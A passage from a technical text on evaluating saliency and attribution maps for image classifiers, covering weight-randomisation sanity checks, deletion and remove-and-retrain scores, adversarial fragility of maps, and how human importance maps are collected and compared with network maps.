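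An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness in an image. It uses no network or labels, so it cannot explain a classifier. Adebayo and colleagues compared its output with maps from common attribution methods for three photographs and found a strong resemblance. The closest matches came from guided backpropagation and its variants, the same methods whose maps hardly changed when the network's weights were randomised. Adebayo and colleagues also cite work by Nie and colleagues, who showed that guided backpropagation partly reconstructs its input.

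People find such maps persuasive because the edges in an image of a bird form a recognisable outline of the bird. Someone who knows that the network answered "bird" sees the beak and the wing in the map and assumes they are the reasons for that answer, even though the map would have looked the same if the network had answered "corn".

### Objections to the check

The result of a weight-randomisation test depends partly on the images. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) point out in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A trained network should respond to the digit, and a random network that reacts to any stroke will respond to it too, so the method may still be sound if the two maps look alike. Photographs with one centred object have the same problem to a lesser degree. In causal terms, the task is a confounder because it shapes both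 the trained network and the images on which researchers compare the maps.

The measure of similarity matters as well. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, examined the structural similarity index (SSIM), one of the measures Adebayo and colleagues used. For each pair of patches from maps $A$ and $B$ it is

$$\frac{c_1 + 2\,m_A m_B}{c_1 + m_A^2 + m_B^2}\cdot\frac{c_2 + 2\,s_{AB}}{c_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2}$$

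where $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the means of the two patches, $s_A^2$ and $s_B^2$ their variances, $s_{AB}$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ constants. If the two patches are unrelated, the covariance is zero and the second factor shrinks to $c_2/(c_2 + s_A^2 + s_B^2)$, which is close to zero when the constant is small. A method that returned fresh random noise for every network would therefore get an excellent score. Plain gradients are speckled, so some of their success may be due to the speckle.

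That can't explain why Grad-CAM passed, because its maps are smooth. But its pass is less clear than it sounds. On Inception v3, its SSIM values were among the highest, along with those of guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, the two methods that failed. Adebayo and colleagues set no threshold for passing, and later publications disagree about which methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) counts only two methods as fully passing both tests, while *Trustworthy Machine Learning* says that SmoothGrad also passes the weight test, although its map turns into a noisy edge picture rather than noise.

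Binder and colleagues also argue that a good map should partly survive randomisation from the top, because the lower layers still work. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and the lake should stay dark in the map whatever the upper weights are. They randomised all the weights above layer 12 of VGG-16 five times. In maps from layer-wise relevance propagation, the outline of a fish and the features of a face remained visible, and the lake and the grass remained unimportant.

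Large activations in the lower layers also tend to keep their influence. Suppose a unit receives two groups with the same number of inputs, and every value in one group is at least five times every value in the other. If random weights give the strong group a positive total, a formula derived by Binder and colleagues shows that the weak group's total will match or exceed it with a probability of at most about 6%. Networks with skip connections lose even less, because features can bypass a randomised layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer of a ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores still correlated strongly with the original ones, so a faithful map should change little.

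The objection about surviving layers is convincing for the early steps of the check, but it does not apply at the 17th and last step. By then Inception v3 had no learned layers left, and the guided backpropagation maps still looked the same. Yona and Greenfeld's objection still applies at that step.

Binder and colleagues started from two conflicting results. Guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than three gradient methods on the randomisation check, but clearly better on a test that covers parts of the image, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They accept the check's premise that an explanation must depend on the network. They conclude that the check can show whether random weights affect a map at all, but that methods should not be ranked by how much their maps change.

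*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström and colleagues, 2024) lists the order in which layers are randomised and the choice of similarity measure among the check's known flaws, and proposes two variants to address them. One averages over repeated samples to reduce the influence of noise. The other, also described in *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström and colleagues, 2023), replaces similarity with a measure of how much more complex the map becomes once all the weights are random. A method that returns noise does not score well on this measure, because its maps are equally complex before and after. The plain gradient might score little better if its speckle comes mostly from the architecture.

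### What passing proves

Passing a weight randomisation test shows that the learned weights affect the map, but not that they affect it in the right way. A program that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass for every image and every network, though its maps would be worthless. Failing is more informative, provided the test uses images for which a trained and a random network should give different maps.

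The rank correlations from such experiments are hard to interpret, as *FedXCrop* (2026) shows. It trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognise crop diseases from photographs of leaves, and then randomised the network's weights, starting from the output layer. The table gives the mean rank correlation with the original map for 40 images of apple leaves.

| Randomised part | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
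|---|---|---|
| Final classifier | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Down to block 18 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| Down to block 14 | 0.29 | 0.32 |
| Down to block 10 | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Down to block 6 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Whole network | 0.18 | 0.26 |

*FedXCrop* concludes that SmoothGrad partly fails because much of its map reflects the structure of the image. The correlation of 0.75 in the first row is weak evidence for this, because all the feature layers were still intact. The last row is better evidence, because the correlation was still 0.26 with no learned weights left. When Adebayo and colleagues compared the gradient maps of 50 photographs with random noise, all their measures averaged within 0.002 of zero. But the *FedXCrop* sample is small and contains only apple leaves. Each picture shows one leaf on a plain background, which is the situation that Yona and Greenfeld warn about.

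This result changes how to interpret another finding from the same study. SmoothGrad's highest value fell on diseased tissue in 61.6% of 250 images, compared with 32.0% for Grad-CAM and 15.6% by chance. This lead is not clear evidence that SmoothGrad is better, because diseased spots differ from healthy leaf in colour and texture, so a method that only follows contrast would also find many of them. The study includes this caveat and another, that its masks of diseased tissue are estimates based on colour.

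### Cues with a known answer

A stricter test needs images in which the researcher decides which evidence the network must use. Yona and Greenfeld built several such tasks to test whether guided backpropagation is as insensitive to the network's weights as the randomisation check suggests.

In the simplest task, a network learned to detect whether the bottom half of a digit had been deleted, which was done to half the digits. On intact digits, its guided backpropagation map differed clearly from that of a random network. In the next task, a rectangle, a circle or nothing was added to each digit. One network learned to name the addition and another to name the digit, both with an accuracy of 0.99. On the same image, the first network's map highlighted the shape and the second's highlighted the digit, with both guided backpropagation and plain gradients.

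This is a better control than random weights. The edges are the same for both networks, so an edge detector would have given two identical maps. Guided backpropagation gave different maps, so its output does depend on something the network has learned.

In the last task, each image joined two small photographs, one from a group of five classes such as espresso and banana, and the other from a second group of classes such as baboon and payphone. The correct label was always the class from the first group, and the position of the two photographs varied. A ResNet18 reached an accuracy of about 0.77 after further training on this task. In an image of an espresso next to a baboon, both methods highlighted only the espresso for this network. The maps covered both photographs for a network with random weights and for one without the further training.

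Yona and Greenfeld infer that both methods pass a fair version of the check, and that the check may be too weak to distinguish between them. However, they show only example maps, without scores over a test set, and they knew which object mattered before they looked at the maps.

Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, reached a less favourable result with a similar design. Each image had a digit in one half and an uninformative patch in the other, with the digit placed randomly at the top or bottom. The plain gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted the patch as well as the digit. When the digit was always at the top, the gradients no longer highlighted the patch. The researchers attribute this to features leaking from one image to another, since the network stays sensitive to both halves when digits can appear in either.

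Similarly, the gradient of Birchfield's network peaked in the corner of pictures without the white square. Such maps correctly show the network's sensitivity, but not the evidence in the particular image. The espresso task may have turned out differently because its second picture always contained a real object that the network had to learn to ignore, but a few example maps aren't enough to confirm this.

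### Finding a cue nobody has mentioned

Planted cues are much harder to find for an auditor who does not know what to look for. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) made networks rely on a planted cue. They reassigned labels so that the original image content was no longer enough to predict them, then added a manipulation, such as a watermark, that correlated with the new labels. A network above a certain accuracy must therefore be using the manipulation, but the maps often understated its importance.

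In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tied backgrounds to labels, and the attribution methods they tested did reveal the reliance on the background. But there the question was already whether the network used the background. A second study by Adebayo and colleagues, *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), removed that advantage. The methods were ineffective when the person reading the maps did not know the cue, above all when it was something like a blurred background, which has no shape of its own. Some maps also pointed to a cue that the network was not using. (How well people do with planted captions in medical images is a separate matter, which later experiments with readers take up.)

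The form of the cue therefore matters as much as the method. A white square or a watermark is compact, and a bright spot over it on the map looks odd to anyone. Missing content is harder to detect. If a researcher deletes the bottom half of a digit and leaves black pixels, neither gradient times input nor integrated gradients with a black baseline can highlight it, however much the network relies on that half being empty.

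### Edges in comparisons with people

Edges can also produce agreement with human maps. In an invented row of ten pixels, a bird occupies pixels 4 to 7. A person marks the whole bird, while an edge detector marks only its two ends. A mild blur then spreads each end mark to the neighbouring pixels, so the detector's map covers pixels 3 to 8, which include the whole bird.

| Map | Values |
|---|---|
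| Person | (0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Blurred edges | (0, 0, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 1, 0, 0) |

The rank correlation is 0.76, and no network was involved. If a classifier had recognised the bird by a watermark in the corner, an attribution method that mostly highlights edges would still have matched the person's map quite well, hiding the fault that the comparison was meant to find.

Linsley and colleagues found almost no correlation between their human maps and bottom-up saliency, which is some reassurance about maps from that game. The problem could still arise elsewhere, because a saliency algorithm differs from an edge detector, and people who draw outlines follow edges by design.

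Researchers can check how much of a network's agreement with human maps comes from training, with little computation, by scoring an edge detector and a copy of the network with random weights against the same maps. If the trained network scores 0.40 and the random copy 0.35, training has added very little agreement, and most of the 0.40 comes from the picture and the architecture. A sharper comparison uses two networks trained to answer different questions about the same images, if people also answer both questions. For example, if one network names the shape and the other reads the digit, the shape network's map should agree better with the marks of people who looked for the shape than with those of people who read the digit.

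## Experiments that alter the image, and the effect of adversarial training

Researchers can use planted cues to test only networks trained for the purpose. For an ordinary classifier, they usually check a map by altering the pixels it ranks highest and recording how the output changes. The result depends heavily on how they alter the pixels. Even changes to the image that are too small to see can alter a gradient map's ranking of the pixels, unless training has made the network resistant to such changes.

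### Deletion and insertion scores

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, proposed the deletion score. It starts with the network's probability for the predicted class on the intact image. A program sets the most important pixels to zero, records the probability again, and continues down the ranking until the image is black. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the fraction of pixels removed. A low score is good, because removing the pixels that matter should make the probability fall quickly. Two invented maps of one image:

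| Fraction removed | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ | 1 | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.23 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |

The insertion test restores the original pixels to a heavily blurred copy of the image in order of importance. The insertion score is the area under the class-probability curve, and higher is better, whereas lower is better for deletion. With a ResNet50 on ImageNet, RISE scored 0.108 for deletion and 0.727 for insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM.

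Petsiuk and colleagues wanted a test without human judges, because scoring a map against a box drawn around the object penalizes the map for correctly marking surroundings that the network used. Whether a map is faithful to the network is therefore a separate question from whether it agrees with people.

Removing pixels can also add evidence. A classifier may mistake an oval patch of photograph on a plain grey canvas for a balloon, so insertion starts from a blurred image. Blurring works badly for deletion because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. According to *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022), deletion favours sharp maps and insertion favours spread-out ones. The paper prefers deletion because the altered images stay closer to the original, whereas its version of insertion starts from a black image.

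### Retraining on the altered images

When half of an image's pixels are blacked out, the predicted probability may fall because the missing pixels mattered or because the image is unlike anything in the training set. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured how large this second effect can be. They replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour. The accuracy of a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information was still there but the first network could not use it.

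The ROAR test (remove and retrain) computes a map for every training and test image, replaces the highest-ranked pixels, and trains new networks from scratch. A larger fall in accuracy indicates a better map. The method was checked on artificial data with 16 inputs, only four of them informative, using the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as if the ranking were good, but with retraining it stayed level until 75% of the inputs had been removed and the informative ones began to disappear.

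The table gives accuracy after removing 90% of the pixels, averaged over five networks. The Sobel filter is an edge detector.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food 101 |
|---|---|---|
| None removed | 76.68% | 84.54% |
| Random | 63.53% | 68.37% |
| Sobel filter | 65.94% | 69.58% |
| Plain gradient | 66.75% | 78.36% |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20% | 80.87% |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38% | 75.69% |
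| SquareGrad | 11.09% | 8.34% |
| VarGrad | 10.41% | 15.69% |

Removing the pixels with the highest gradients lowered accuracy less than removing pixels at random. Removing the pixels ranked highest by SmoothGrad lowered it even less, leaving 83.14% on Food 101, almost the accuracy on intact images. SquareGrad and VarGrad use the same noisy copies of the image as SmoothGrad, but removing the pixels they ranked highest lowered accuracy far more than random removal.

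The plain gradient did worse than random partly because of how Hooker and colleagues ranked the pixels. They kept the signs of the derivatives, so pixels with large negative derivatives came last and stayed in the image. When they squared the values, which ranks pixels by absolute size, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did slightly better than random, which is still a poor result. The maps of Simonyan and colleagues use absolute values, so the "worse than random" result does not apply to them directly.

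Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundant features are a problem for ROAR. If a bird's head and its tail each identify the species, a network retrained without the head may be just as accurate, even though the original network used only the head. The retrained networks also differ from the network whose map is being tested. ROAR measures how much information about the class the remaining pixels hold, which is only indirect evidence of what the original network used.

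### Holes that reveal the class, and the advantage of blur

The holes can carry information. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a network that decides whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, so removing the marked pixels leaves a hole on the left for one class and on the right for the other. A retrained network can infer the class from the hole's position, so its accuracy stays high and the good map gets a bad score. The paper's alternative, ROAD, fills the holes with values that make their shape hard to detect. It needs no retraining and cuts computation by up to 99%.

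Removing a connected block of pixels also lowers accuracy much more than removing the same number of scattered pixels. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, removed random pixels from photographs of birds, either scattered or in a single rectangle. Neither pattern depends on any network. With half the image gone, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy for scattered pixels and 28.2% for the rectangle. With 90% gone, they reached 62.0% and 5.3%. Scattered pixels are easy to guess from their neighbours, but a rectangle can remove a whole part of the bird, such as a wing.

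Blurring a map makes its highest-ranked pixels more connected, which should improve its ROAR score. It did in 76 of 81 comparisons, across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three amounts of removal. With ROAD, blurring improved the score in 78 of 81. But a blur applied only to the finished map cannot add information about the network, and Song and colleagues prove that a map can lose all such information and still score better. Suppose an image has two pixels and the label equals the first. A map that is faithful to the network ranks the pixel the network uses highest. If the network uses the second pixel, ROAR removes that one, and the label can still be read from the first. A rule that always ranks the first pixel highest scores better because ROAR then removes the label every time, but its map is the same for every network and so contains no information about any of them.

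In their experiments, the smoothness of the removed region accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy between methods. This may partly explain the lead of SquareGrad and VarGrad, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods tended to remove whole objects. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also found that smoothing one method's maps brought its ROAR result level with Grad-CAM's. Similar caution applies to FORGrad's gains on insertion and deletion.

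Human importance maps are smooth, so blurring a gradient map can raise its agreement with them as well as its faithfulness score. An improvement on one measure therefore does not confirm an improvement on the other. A comparison needs a random map with the same smoothness as a control.

### How consistent the scores are

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, examined whether such scores rank methods in the same order from one image to the next. They used a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, four attribution methods and an edge detector, and all 10,000 test images. For each map, they replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels and averaged the drop in probability. They measured the agreement between the images' rankings with Krippendorff's α:

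$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ the disagreement expected by chance, so identical rankings give 1 and random ones give about 0. Researchers often treat values below 0.65 as unreliable. The highest value was 0.48, partly because the edge detector nearly always ranked low. Without the edge detector, the value was 0.37. Filling the removed pixels with random colours instead of the average colour lowered it to 0.13.

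Low agreement between images does not prove that the score is faulty, because one method may be better for frogs and another for ships. But the rankings also changed with the settings. When the most important pixels were replaced first, gradient times input was best with the average colour, and a version of SHAP was best with random colours. When the least important pixels were replaced first, the ranking reversed, and the edge detector was among the two best methods. The edge detector gives low values to large flat areas such as a plain sky, and painting over these removes little that the network needs.

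Tomsett and colleagues tested only one network and presented their results as a warning rather than a general law. Later work on larger networks supports the warning. *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper, 2024) compared 14 attribution methods and two controls (an edge detector and a map of random values) on five architectures and three datasets. The average deletion score was 0.302 for the random map and 0.310 for Grad-CAM, so Grad-CAM was no better than the random map by this measure.

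### Tiny adversarial changes instead of removal

Nieradzik and colleagues therefore alter pixels slightly instead of removing them. They change every pixel value by one brightness level out of 255, up or down, whichever increases the network's error. This is an adversarial attack, a small change designed to mislead a network. They then undo the change pixel by pixel in order of importance and measure the area under the probability curve. With a good map, the original probability should return quickly.

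The curves were much steadier, with the probability rising or staying level in 96.7% of steps, compared with 67.1% for insertion on a black image. The random map came last in all 15 combinations of dataset and architecture, but in only two under the deletion score. Rankings also agreed slightly better across the combinations, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.47, compared with 0.43 for insertion on a blurred image and 0.24 for deletion. SmoothGrad scored highest at 0.562, and the plain gradient came second at 0.544. Grad-CAM scored 0.477.

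However, the test's construction favours gradients. Let $g_i$ be the derivative of the loss with respect to pixel value $i$. The attack adds ε times the sign of $g_i$, so for small ε

$$L(x^*) \approx L(x) + \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$$

Undoing the change at pixel $i$ lowers the loss by about $\varepsilon|g_i|$, so to a first approximation no order of restoration can beat ranking the pixels by the absolute gradient of the loss. The test measures sensitivity to tiny changes, which a plain gradient map shows by definition. It is a useful check on maps meant to show sensitivity, but Grad-CAM and integrated gradients measure something else, so their lower scores do not show that they are worse at identifying which parts of the image contribute to the decision.

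### Invisible changes that alter the map

Small changes to an image can also alter its importance map. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani and colleagues (2017) searched for changes to a photograph that a person would barely notice and that altered the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. They found such changes for several kinds of map, including plain and integrated gradients. *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives an example in which a network assigned "bull mastiff" a probability of 0.7308 for a photograph and 0.7307 for a nearly identical copy, yet the two gradient maps were very different.

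Curvature explains how this can happen. If δ is the change to the image and $H$ the matrix of second derivatives of the score, then for small changes

$$S(x+\delta) \approx S(x) + \nabla S(x)^\top \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top H \delta, \qquad \nabla S(x+\delta) \approx \nabla S(x) + H\delta$$

The score can stay the same while $H\delta$ is large. For example, suppose an image has three pixels and its score is $2x_1 + 100x_2x_3$. At the image (1, 0, 0), the score is 2 and the gradient is (2, 0, 0). Raising the third pixel by 0.03, about eight brightness levels out of 255, leaves the score at 2 but changes the gradient to (2, 3, 0), so the second pixel goes from having no importance to being the most important.

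*Seven Myths in Machine Learning Research* (2019) gives a geometric explanation in which an ordinary adversarial attack pushes an image across the boundary between two classes, while an attack on the map moves it along the boundary. A ReLU network's score consists of flat pieces, so it has no curvature in the strict sense, but it bends sharply where the pieces meet. In the earlier worked example, this happened when one pixel passed 5 and the gradient changed abruptly. A photograph has many thousands of pixel values, so many small bends can add up.

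Ghorbani and colleagues attribute the fragility to the network rather than to the attribution methods. That is right for a plain gradient map, which correctly describes the altered image's gradient. But the fragility is a problem for anyone who wants to know why the network answered "bull mastiff", since the original and altered photographs presumably have the same explanation. It also affects comparisons with people, who would mark both photographs alike. A researcher can check this by repeating the correlation on slightly noisy copies of each image.

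SmoothGrad's averaging removes bends narrower than the noise but leaves broad ones. It evens out an abrupt jump like the one at 5, but in the three-pixel example it still gives (2, 0, 0) and then (2, 3, 0), because the gradient there changes at the same rate everywhere and the noise cancels out. SmoothGrad changes only the map, whereas replacing ReLU with SoftPlus changes the network and limits the second derivative of each unit to β/4.

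### Why adversarially trained networks have clearer gradients

Adversarial training reduces the network's sensitivity directly. At each step, it searches for the small change δ that increases the loss most, and then adjusts the weights θ to lower the loss on the altered image:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta, y;\theta)\Big]$$

For small ε, the inner maximum is about $L + \varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|$, as in the previous test. The second term penalizes sensitivity to every pixel, so sensitivity remains only where it improves classification enough to outweigh the penalty.

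Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) reported in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that the plain gradients of adversarially trained networks follow edges and other features that people recognise, even without smoothing. They also analysed a simple case that suggests a possible reason. In a version with invented numbers, each of 10,000 pixels favours the right class by 0.03 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean of these pixels points to the right class in 99.9% of images. One further pixel is either 1 or −1 and is right in 95% of images. Ordinary training will use the many weak pixels. If an attacker shifts each of them by 0.06, their mean reverses and accuracy drops to about 0.1%, while the strong pixel is still right in 95% of images.

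Adversarial training therefore favours the strong pixel, which lowers accuracy somewhat. The first classifier's gradient map covers all 10,000 weak pixels, while the second's has a single peak. In a photograph, the outline of a dog resembles the strong pixel because its contrast is too great for small changes to erase. Faint statistical patterns in the fur or the grass are more like the weak pixels.

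Etmann and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, argue that clearer maps are a general property of robust networks rather than a side effect of adversarial training. The argument is exact for a linear classifier without a constant, whose score is $w^\top x$. The distance from an image to the decision boundary is

$$\frac{|w^\top x|}{\|w\|} = \|x\|\,|\cos\angle(w,x)|$$

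For the image (3, 4), a linear classifier with weights (3, 4) and no bias term has its decision boundary at a distance of 5, while one with weights (4, −2) has it at 0.89. The gradient of such a classifier is its weight vector, and the more it resembles the image, the larger the change needed to alter the decision. The relation is looser in a real network because the gradient differs from image to image.

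A gradient that resembles the image can match the outlines in human importance maps, but this match is hard to interpret because an edge map can match them for the same reason.

*Which Models Have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) proposed a later explanation for why some networks have gradients that look natural to people. Natural photographs occupy a small part of the space of possible images. If a network hardly responds to changes that lead out of that part, its gradient is small in those directions and therefore points mostly towards other natural images. The explanation applies to adversarial training as well as to penalties on large gradients and training with noise. Too much robustness can spoil the effect, because the network then also hardly responds to changes that turn one natural image into another.

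For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels have the same value $a$ in every natural image. A score with gradient (40, −36) and a score with gradient (2, 2) both equal $4a$ on all such images, although the first gradient looks like speckle and the second is smooth. The scores differ only on images that never occur naturally, such as (1, 0).

### More human-like features or a smoother function

The gradient maps of adversarially trained networks match human importance maps unusually well, and the two examples suggest different reasons. In the example with 10,000 weak pixels, training changed the evidence the network uses, so the two classifiers disagree about some images. In the two-pixel example, the classifiers agree on every natural image, but the smooth map would still match a person's marks better. Real adversarial training probably both changes the evidence a network uses and smooths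 its map. It lowers accuracy, which suggests that the network stops using some useful evidence, but smoother activation functions and gradient penalties can also make maps cleaner.

Researchers could separate the two effects by blurring an ordinary network's maps until they are as smooth as those of the adversarially trained one. If the gap in agreement disappears, smoothness is enough to explain it. Maps made by covering large regions of the image offer another check, since they do not depend on derivatives. If these maps also agree better with human maps after adversarial training, the training has probably changed which parts of the image the network uses.

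Even then, those parts need not be the right ones. If every car picture has a high-contrast white square in the corner, changes of a few brightness levels cannot remove it. Adversarial training does not penalize the network for relying on the square, and the clearer map may only show this shortcut more sharply.

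## How human importance maps are collected and scored against network maps

The same Grad-CAM maps can appear to match human maps fairly well or no better than chance, depending on what researchers asked people to do and how they scored the agreement. Both vary so much between studies that the scores are rarely directly comparable.

### Revealing a picture piece by piece

The two-player guessing game from Linsley and colleagues is called Clicktionary. The student, who had to name the object in a picture, started with a blank canvas because a blurred version of the picture would have let them guess from the overall scene. Once the teacher clicked, the game uncovered squares of 18 by 18 pixels wherever the teacher moved the mouse over the 300 by 300 pixel picture. Each square had to lie close to the previous one, which stopped teachers from scattering dots whose pattern might give the object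 away.

Maps averaged over all players combine the results of stronger and weaker pairs. Pairs who needed fewer squares produced more concentrated maps and agreed more closely with each other. In the first experiment, their split-half correlation was 0.94, compared with 0.89 for the slower pairs.

Clicktionary needs two people online at the same time, and its published set covers only 200 ImageNet pictures. *Learning what and where to attend* (Linsley, Shiebler and colleagues, 2018) replaced the student with a network and called the new game ClickMe. The player saw a picture with its category written above it and painted over the parts that mattered most for recognising it. The network received the painted parts on a blank canvas. *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (Fel, Felipe and colleagues, 2022) identifies this network as VGG16. To speed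 up the game, the network received 21 by 21 pixels for every 14 by 14 the player painted. The round ended when the right category was among the network's top five predictions, or after seven seconds. Faster rounds earned more points, and the best players won prizes.

ClickMe's 1,235 players produced 472,946 maps of 196,499 ImageNet pictures. The dataset is far larger than Clicktionary, but with about 2.4 maps per picture, it is less reliable for any single picture. The maps of animals nearly always emphasise the face, even for snakes. Those of vehicles and other objects emphasise the front and distinctive parts such as wheels and cockpits.

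A network partner could bias the maps if players learned to mark what it responds to instead of what they would need to recognise the object themselves. Linsley and colleagues found a strong correlation between ClickMe and Clicktionary maps, which suggests that any such bias is small. The network may still affect how much people paint. It failed to recognise the object in time in 47% of rounds, and the dataset includes the maps from those rounds. Players keep painting for the full seven seconds when the network fails, so objects that VGG16 often fails to recognise probably have larger marked areas.

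To check that the marked parts are enough for people to recognize what a picture shows, Linsley and colleagues showed partly masked pictures to 120 new participants, who had 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. One group saw the parts ranked highest by ClickMe maps, and the other saw the parts ranked highest by SALICON, a dataset of where people look when viewing pictures freely. The first group reached its highest accuracy when 40% of the ClickMe area was visible, which was 6% of the picture's pixels. The second group needed the whole picture to reach the same accuracy. This is good evidence that the maps contain what people need for recognition, though detecting an animal is easier than naming the category, and the test used only 80 pictures.

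### Deblurring, outlining, ranking and looking

In *Human Attention in Visual Question Answering*, Das, Agrawal and colleagues (2016) showed people a blurred picture and a question about it. People rubbed the picture with the mouse to sharpen the parts they needed for the answer, and rubbing a part repeatedly sharpened it further. Each person's map is therefore graded, with light marks where they searched and strong marks where they found something. The map also depends on the question. For the same photograph, people sharpened the floor when asked about the type of surface, and the player and racket when asked which game was being played.

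Das and colleagues tried three versions and tested each by asking new people to answer the questions from the sharpened pictures:

| What the person who sharpened the picture saw | Accuracy of new people |
|---|---|
| Blurred picture and question | 75.2% |
| Blurred picture, question and answer | 78.7% |
| Blurred picture, original picture, question and answer | 71.2% |
| (New people saw the original picture) | 80.0% |

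Without the answer, people often stopped too early. Someone counting three players might sharpen only two and answer "two". With the original picture in view, people were bad at imagining what a stranger would need. Das and colleagues used the version that showed the answer but not the original picture to collect maps for nearly 60,000 pairs of a picture and a question.

Other researchers have people mark the intact picture. According to Müller and colleagues, Singh and colleagues asked for polygons around the relevant areas, and Mohseni and colleagues let people draw around them freely. Radiologists' outlines of abnormalities on X-rays are maps of the same kind. A single outline gives each point a value of one or zero, so graded values appear only after averaging over people. Zhang and colleagues divided the picture into segments and asked people to rank them by relevance. This gives a full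 ranking from each person, but it encourages people to rank all parts of the object ahead of its surroundings.

All these methods record deliberate choices, but people may not know which parts of an image they use to recognise it. They may outline the whole object because that seems the right answer, or mark an entire desert when a small patch would have been enough.

Eye tracking avoids this problem but has others. People tend to look at faces and at the middle of the picture, and they can recognize the category of a scene at a glance, without moving their eyes to the parts that identify it. They also look in likely places for an object that isn't there, so a fixation may record a failed search. Viewing times in these studies range from 150 milliseconds, in the work of van Dyck and colleagues, to unlimited.

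### One network and three human tasks

Müller and colleagues tested how much the choice of task matters. They used 60 pictures from Places365, a collection of scene photographs: 20 of single objects (lighthouses and windmills), 20 of indoor scenes (offices and dining rooms) and 20 of landscapes (deserts and wheat fields). The 25 participants categorised all 60 pictures three times. In the first round they pressed a key for the category while a camera tracked their eyes (spontaneous gaze). In the second they deliberately looked at the most relevant areas (gaze-pointing), and in the third they drew a polygon around the relevant area (drawing). The network maps came from applying Grad-CAM to ResNet-152, a 152-layer convolutional network.

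The eye-movement maps summed the fixations of all participants, weighted by duration and spread over a small area around each one. The drawing maps counted how many polygons covered each pixel. Müller and colleagues then scored the agreement in two ways. One was Pearson's correlation over the whole picture. For the other, they kept only the top 5% of each map and computed the Dice score of the two masks $A$ and $B$:

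$$D = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

When the masks are the same size, this is the fraction of one mask that the other covers. Two masks placed at random would overlap by about 0.05 on average.

| Human task | Dice: objects | Dice: indoor scenes | Dice: landscapes | Correlation: objects | Correlation: indoor scenes | Correlation: landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spontaneous gaze | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
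| Gaze-pointing | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Drawing | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.55 |

With the Dice score, the effect of the task depended on the type of picture (interaction p < 0.001). Drawing scored clearly higher than both gaze tasks only on objects, and on landscapes it scored close to the chance value of 0.05. With the correlation, there was no significant interaction (p = 0.78), and drawing scored highest on every type of picture.

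The same maps of the landscape drawings have a Dice score of 0.06 and a correlation of 0.55. Müller and colleagues explain that the Dice score compares the areas that matter most, while the correlation compares how importance is spread over the whole picture. Two maps can both give the ground more importance than the sky and still peak in different places. In the deserts, some participants outlined all the sand and others an arbitrary patch, so the peak of their combined map may not mean much.

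The examples show several reasons for disagreement. People favoured the top of a lighthouse or windmill, while Grad-CAM tended to mark the lower part. Grad-CAM missed a lighthouse in the snow entirely, and in an image of a lighthouse in a town, it marked a car. Spontaneous gaze also went to boats near the lighthouses, so the human maps included objects that were irrelevant to the category and that Grad-CAM usually did not mark.

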